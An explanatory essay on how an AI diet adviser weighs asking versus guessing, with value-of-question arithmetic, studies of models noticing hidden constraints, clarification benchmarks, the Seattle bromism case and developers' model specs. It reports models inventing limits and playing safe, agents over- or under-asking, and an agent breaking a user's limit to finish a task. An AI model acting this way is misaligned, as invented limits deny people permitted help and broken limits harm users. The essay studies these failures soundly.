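Suppose the adviser is choosing between two dinners. Plan A is a roast, which is worth 10 to the man if he has an oven and nothing if he doesn't. Plan B is a stew, which is worth 6 either way. The adviser thinks there is a 70 percent chance that he has an oven. If it has to choose at once, it should choose the roast, which is worth 7 on average. If it asks first, it can recommend the roast when he has an oven and the stew when he doesn't:

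$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 6 = 8.8$$

The question is therefore worth 1.8, less the bother of answering it. If *p* is the chance of an oven, the general formula is:

$$\text{value of asking} = \big[\,10p + 6(1-p)\,\big] - \max(10p,\ 6)$$

| Chance of an oven | Best plan without asking | Worth without asking | Worth after asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Stew | 6 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
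| 30% | Stew | 6 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| 60% | Either | 6 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| 70% | Roast | 7 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| 95% | Roast | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.3 |

If the bother of answering counts as a loss of 0.5 for the man, the adviser should ask only when the chance that he has an oven is between about 13 and 92 percent, and otherwise guess. A question is also useless if no answer would change the plan, however uncertain the adviser is.

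Asking about a serious danger adds little value when the adviser can avoid the danger without asking and lose little by doing so. Suppose a dinner with peanuts is worth 10 and the same dinner without them is worth 9, but one person in 100 has an allergy that would make the dinner with peanuts worth −1,000. An adviser that can't ask about allergies should leave out the peanuts and get 9. An adviser that can ask leaves them out only for people with the allergy, which raises the average to 9.99, so the question is worth 0.99.

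An adviser that never considers allergies will serve the peanuts, which have an average value of −0.1. Thinking of the allergy is therefore worth 9.1, about nine times as much as asking about it. The adviser can use the formula to value only the questions it has thought of.

### Noticing a limit

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. When the company Opper AI later tested 53 models, only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

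Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a correct answer is little evidence that a model has noticed an unstated requirement. A model asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash might recommend driving because the car has to be there, or because driving seems the safer answer to any question of this kind. To tell these apart, they also ask about someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that has understood the requirement will now recommend walking.

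They wrote 100 pairs of questions like this, in which a small edit removes the limit. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can carry. Five people judged each version, and a pair stayed in the test only if at least four of them agreed on each answer. Ten models then answered every question seven times. The score, called *selectivity*, is how much more often a model chooses the option that respects the limit when the limit applies than when it doesn't:

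$$S = P(\text{respects the limit} \mid \text{limit applies}) - P(\text{respects the limit} \mid \text{no limit})$$

A model that always plays safe scores 0. The table gives the results for four of the models and for the human raters.

| | Respects the limit when it applies | Respects it when it doesn't apply | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
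| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The human score is somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to select the questions. Still, all ten models invented limits more often than they missed real ones. In a diet, this is the less harmful error, since an invented allergy makes meals slightly less varied, while a missed one can put someone in the hospital. But an adviser that assumes nobody can bake, digest beans or spare an hour will recommend expensive food to people who would have been fine with something cheaper.

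Li and colleagues also ran a broader test with 500 prompts and 14 models. On questions where a hidden limit applied, the models were right 84 percent of the time on average. When the limit was that an object had to be in a particular place, as with the car wash, they were right only 61.5 percent of the time.

An experiment with seven open-weight models suggests why. Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and measured how strongly each model favored walking. As the distance grew, that preference fell smoothly for a trip to a coffee shop and in nearly the same way, from a lower starting point, for a trip to the car wash. The models treated the car's presence more like a penalty, which a short enough walk could outweigh, than a constraint, which would have made distance irrelevant. Six of the seven recommended walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving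 only somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

Better prompts didn't help much. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the broad test by nine points but didn't improve its selectivity on the pairs. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model that the researchers had planned to compare showed an improvement. These models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may well be more selective.

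### Looking before asking

An AI agent that can use a person's apps and files may be able to find an unstated limit without asking. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests this with 205 scenarios based on actions that people can automate on an iPhone. For example, when a user asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space, the agent should spare active projects and files with no backup. The agent can check for backups even though the user doesn't mention them.

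Another language model simulated the phone, following written rules that the agent couldn't see. Each scenario typically had three to five requirements, and the agent had to meet all of them to pass. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3 percent of the scenarios.

An agent that fails about half the scenarios may still meet most of the unstated requirements. If it meets each of four requirements 83 percent of the time, independently, it meets all four in only about 47 percent of scenarios. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also made the scenarios hard on purpose. An AI planner kept revising each draft until a leading model failed it, and the researchers later discarded any scenario that all the leading models passed. The score is useful for comparing models, but everyday requests are probably easier.

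### Asking too much and too little

Gaps are common even in questions that people wrote carefully. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a language model to search popular test sets for questions that have no single meaning without more context. The title is an example, since it doesn't say which championship. Depending on the test set, between 16 percent and more than half of the questions were like this. Models did worse on these questions, and rewriting them to remove the ambiguity improved the scores.

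A model can notice that a user has left a preference unstated and still not ask about it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) concludes that language models recognize ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions.

When agents ask for clarification, they often ask poor questions. *LHAW* (2026) removed details from long tasks and gave agents a simulated user who could supply them. Another language model then looked for faults in the agents' questions, and the most common was combining several questions in one. In trials where it asked anything, GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification 38 percent of the time, while Gemini models asked for too little 31 percent of the time. Across all models, agents asked for too little clarification in 26 percent of trials overall and 48 percent of those where the task failed. Poor questions may have caused some of those failures, but difficult tasks could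 also make both poor questions and failure more likely.

Training can teach a model to ask fewer, more useful questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model called CLARITI to ask about software tasks before an agent starts work, favoring questions that mattered to the task and that a user could be expected to answer. The agent succeeded on 36.8 percent of tasks with CLARITI's questions, about the same as with GPT-5's, but CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions and GPT-5 asked 5.1. Beyond a certain point, more questions often had no effect or made the results worse, because irrelevant answers distracted the agent.

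The users in that study were also simulated. They never got bored, so the study could measure the number of questions asked but not the number at which a real person would give up. The study's subject also matters, because a person may not know which version of a software library they need but does know whether they have an oven.

How often an agent asks questions depends on both the model and its *harness*, the software that connects the model to its tools and to the user. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested different combinations of models and harnesses on 48 tasks with missing or ambiguous information. The rate of questions varied more between harnesses than between models, and so did the estimated benefit of asking. The company that builds a diet app therefore has a lot of influence over whether the app asks about ovens, even if another company trained the model.

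*AM-Bench* also scores task completion separately from respect for the user's limits. If it counted only finished tasks, an agent that broke a limit to finish would score higher than one that rightly stopped to ask.

### Turning a conversation into a program

To plan a diet, a language model can talk with the man and write down his requirements as constraints, and a linear program can then find the cheapest plan that meets them.

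The weak point is the translation. As earlier tests on logistics problems found, models write parts of a program incorrectly more often than they leave them out. Suppose the man says he is fine with chicken twice a week. If *c* is the number of 100-gram servings, the model could write either of these:

$$c \ge 2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad c \le 2$$

If the program requires at least two servings of chicken, the cheapest plan contains two and costs about $1.16 more a week than flour and beans. If it allows at most two, the cheapest plan contains none, because adding chicken would raise the cost. The man is unlikely to read the inequalities, so the AI adviser should explain them in ordinary words, such as "I've allowed up to two servings of chicken, but the cheapest plan has none."

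The program can also help the model decide what to ask, by working out how much each possible limit would add to the bill. In the invented shop, leaving out beans adds only 3.5 cents a day, so if the adviser suspects that the man dislikes them, it can leave them out without asking. But if he can neither bake nor cook dried beans, he has to live on bread, which adds about $2 a day. A wrong guess about whether he can cook could waste that $2 a day or leave him with flour he can't use and nothing to eat, so the adviser should ask about cooking first.

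Nutrition is the easiest part of such a plan to evaluate, because a computer can add up the nutrients and compare them with the requirements. Culture and practicality are harder to evaluate. Another language model can only predict whether a family would find a menu familiar and have time to cook it, and the Swedish school trials showed that kitchen staff discover many details only by cooking the food.

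### The man who replaced table salt

A case from Seattle shows what can happen when nobody finds out what a question is for. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbor was poisoning him. He initially reported taking no medications or supplements. His physical examination was normal, but the blood test results reproduced in El.kz's *Case of bromism influenced by use of AI* (2025) include a chloride level of 126 millimoles per liter, above the normal range of 98 to 108.

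He became more paranoid and began to hallucinate, and the hospital held him in a psychiatric ward against his will. Bromism, a syndrome that results from long exposure to bromide, had caused his symptoms. Doctors once used bromide as a sedative, and according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*, bromism was linked to nearly 10 percent of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century.

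The man had been worried that table salt (sodium chloride) might harm him, and he consulted ChatGPT about how to remove chloride from his diet. He then bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. His chloride level appeared high only because common laboratory tests can register bromide as chloride. He recovered with treatment.

Eichenberger and colleagues never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so they don't know how he worded his question, whether he mentioned food, what answer he got, or whether he ignored a warning. When they asked ChatGPT a similar question, about what could replace chloride, the answers included bromide. The reply included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible but doesn't confirm it, and a single case can't show how often such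 things happen.

Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, referred the publication to its terms of service, which state that its services aren't intended for diagnosing or treating health conditions. According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, a spokesperson also said in 2025 that the company was training its products to encourage people to seek professional advice.

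If the man's account is right, the chatbot didn't know that he planned to eat the substitute. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the answer could have been correct for somebody else. This resembles the peanut example. The chatbot could have asked what the substitute was for. It could also have added that nobody should eat sodium bromide, which would have taken everyone else a few seconds to read.

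The doctors also had trouble learning about the bromide. The laboratory results didn't point to bromism until the doctors knew about his long exposure (Psychiatric Times, 2025). They had asked about medications and supplements, but he may have thought of sodium bromide as neither, since to him it was salt.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how they want their models to interpret requests. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks its models to consider a person's immediate desires, final goals, and "background desiderata," which are implicit standards that a response should meet even if they are "not something the user might mention if asked to articulate their final goals." The document's example is a programmer who would rather Claude didn't switch to a different programming language. A background desideratum is very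 close to an unstated constraint, and by this definition, asking people about their goals may not reveal it.

The constitution also says that Claude shouldn't make unreasonable assumptions about what somebody "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Anthropic sees drawbacks in caution too, and says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage on the opposite danger, that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own and risks being paternalistic.

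In the Spec's example, a user is about to send an angry email. The model can point out that the user might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will decide as the user's decision. By the same reasoning, a diet adviser could tell a man that his sausages contain a lot of salt, but it shouldn't order lentils instead without telling him.

The two companies want much the same thing here. Neither document gives a rule for the hardest part, deciding when an ambiguity is genuine enough to justify a question, so both leave it to the model's judgment. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The documents describe what the companies are aiming for, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI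 admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### The limits of asking

People can't list limits they have never noticed, so a question like "Do you have any other requirements?" wouldn't have kept the bouillon out of Dantzig's diet. Questions about facts work better than questions about requirements. If the adviser asks a woman what she cooked this week and when she got home each day, it may learn that she has half an hour for dinner, although she has never thought of this as a constraint.

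Questions also tire people. If the bother of each answer subtracts 0.5 from the benefit, 20 questions subtract 10, which is as much as the roast is worth. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warns of approval fatigue if an assistant asks users to confirm trivial actions.

Even a careful answer can be wrong, and its accuracy depends on the wording of the question. A man asked whether he likes cooking may be thinking of Sunday lunch, and he might answer differently if the question were about 90 minutes every evening. Suppose that 10 percent of the answers about the oven are wrong, whether the man has one or not, perhaps because some people don't count a small countertop oven and others forget that theirs is broken. After a yes, the chance of an oven is 95 percent, and after a no it is still 21 percent. The adviser should follow the answer in both cases, but the average result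 falls from 8.8 to 8.34:

$$0.7 \times 0.9 \times 10 + 0.34 \times 6 = 8.34$$

Here 0.34 is the chance that the man says no. The value of the question has fallen from 1.8 to 1.34, and if the answers were much less reliable, it wouldn't be worth asking.

An adviser that remembers earlier conversations can ask fewer questions, but the user gives up some privacy. A detailed food profile can reveal a person's religion, illnesses, income and pregnancy. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example from the new Model Spec's section on memories and other context. A user tells ChatGPT that she is pregnant, and in another conversation asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should keep the pregnancy out of the message.

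That rule limits what the model discloses, but not how much the company stores. Memories also go out of date, like the dietary surveys that missed newer foods. If the man moves to an apartment without an oven, an adviser that relies on memory will still be confident that he has one. Asking again about a few important facts avoids this problem, and the adviser can often discard the answers once the plan is finished.

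### Showing a draft

The adviser can show the man a plan and ask what he dislikes about it, rather than asking about his preferences in the abstract. Anne Dantzig found the faults in the computer's menus this way.

A draft can save a great many questions. Suppose there are 20 limits that people sometimes have, and each applies to 5 percent of them, independently. A questionnaire needs 20 answers to find an average of one limit per person. A particular draft might break only four of the 20, because it needs an oven, contains beans, takes an hour and fills the freezer. The chance that none of those four applies to the man is:

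$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$$

About four in five people could therefore accept the first draft without answering any questions. The others would say what was wrong and get a new draft. No answer to the remaining 16 questions would have changed this plan.

The 2025 Model Spec has an example of this approach. A user asks for a business trip to London and tells the assistant to go ahead and book everything. The assistant first replies with a short outline that includes its assumptions, such as nonstop flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks for corrections. The user never mentioned a budget, but can quickly tell whether $4,000 is right.

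A diet adviser can make its draft easier to criticize by including the cooking time, the equipment and the weekly amount of each main food. "Beans, 2.7 pounds a week" is easier to object to than a page of recipes that repeatedly use beans.

An adviser still has to interpret a complaint, because a man who says there are too many beans might be just as unhappy with lentils. This is a good time to ask him why he objects, because he now has a definite reason in mind and his answer will affect the next plan.

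Unlike questions, drafts can make people settle for something mediocre because it is already in front of them, and the man won't complain about the absence of a dish he would have loved but never thought of. Showing a few different plans reduces this problem but gives people more to read. It also isn't clear from the experiments how well drafts work with real people, since CLARITI, for one, asked all its questions before the agent began.

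A more serious weakness is that people can object only to what they recognize as wrong. The man in Seattle followed a plan for three months without seeing anything wrong with it. The adviser has to check the plan for such dangers itself, and ask about allergies, medicines and pregnancy before showing anyone a menu.
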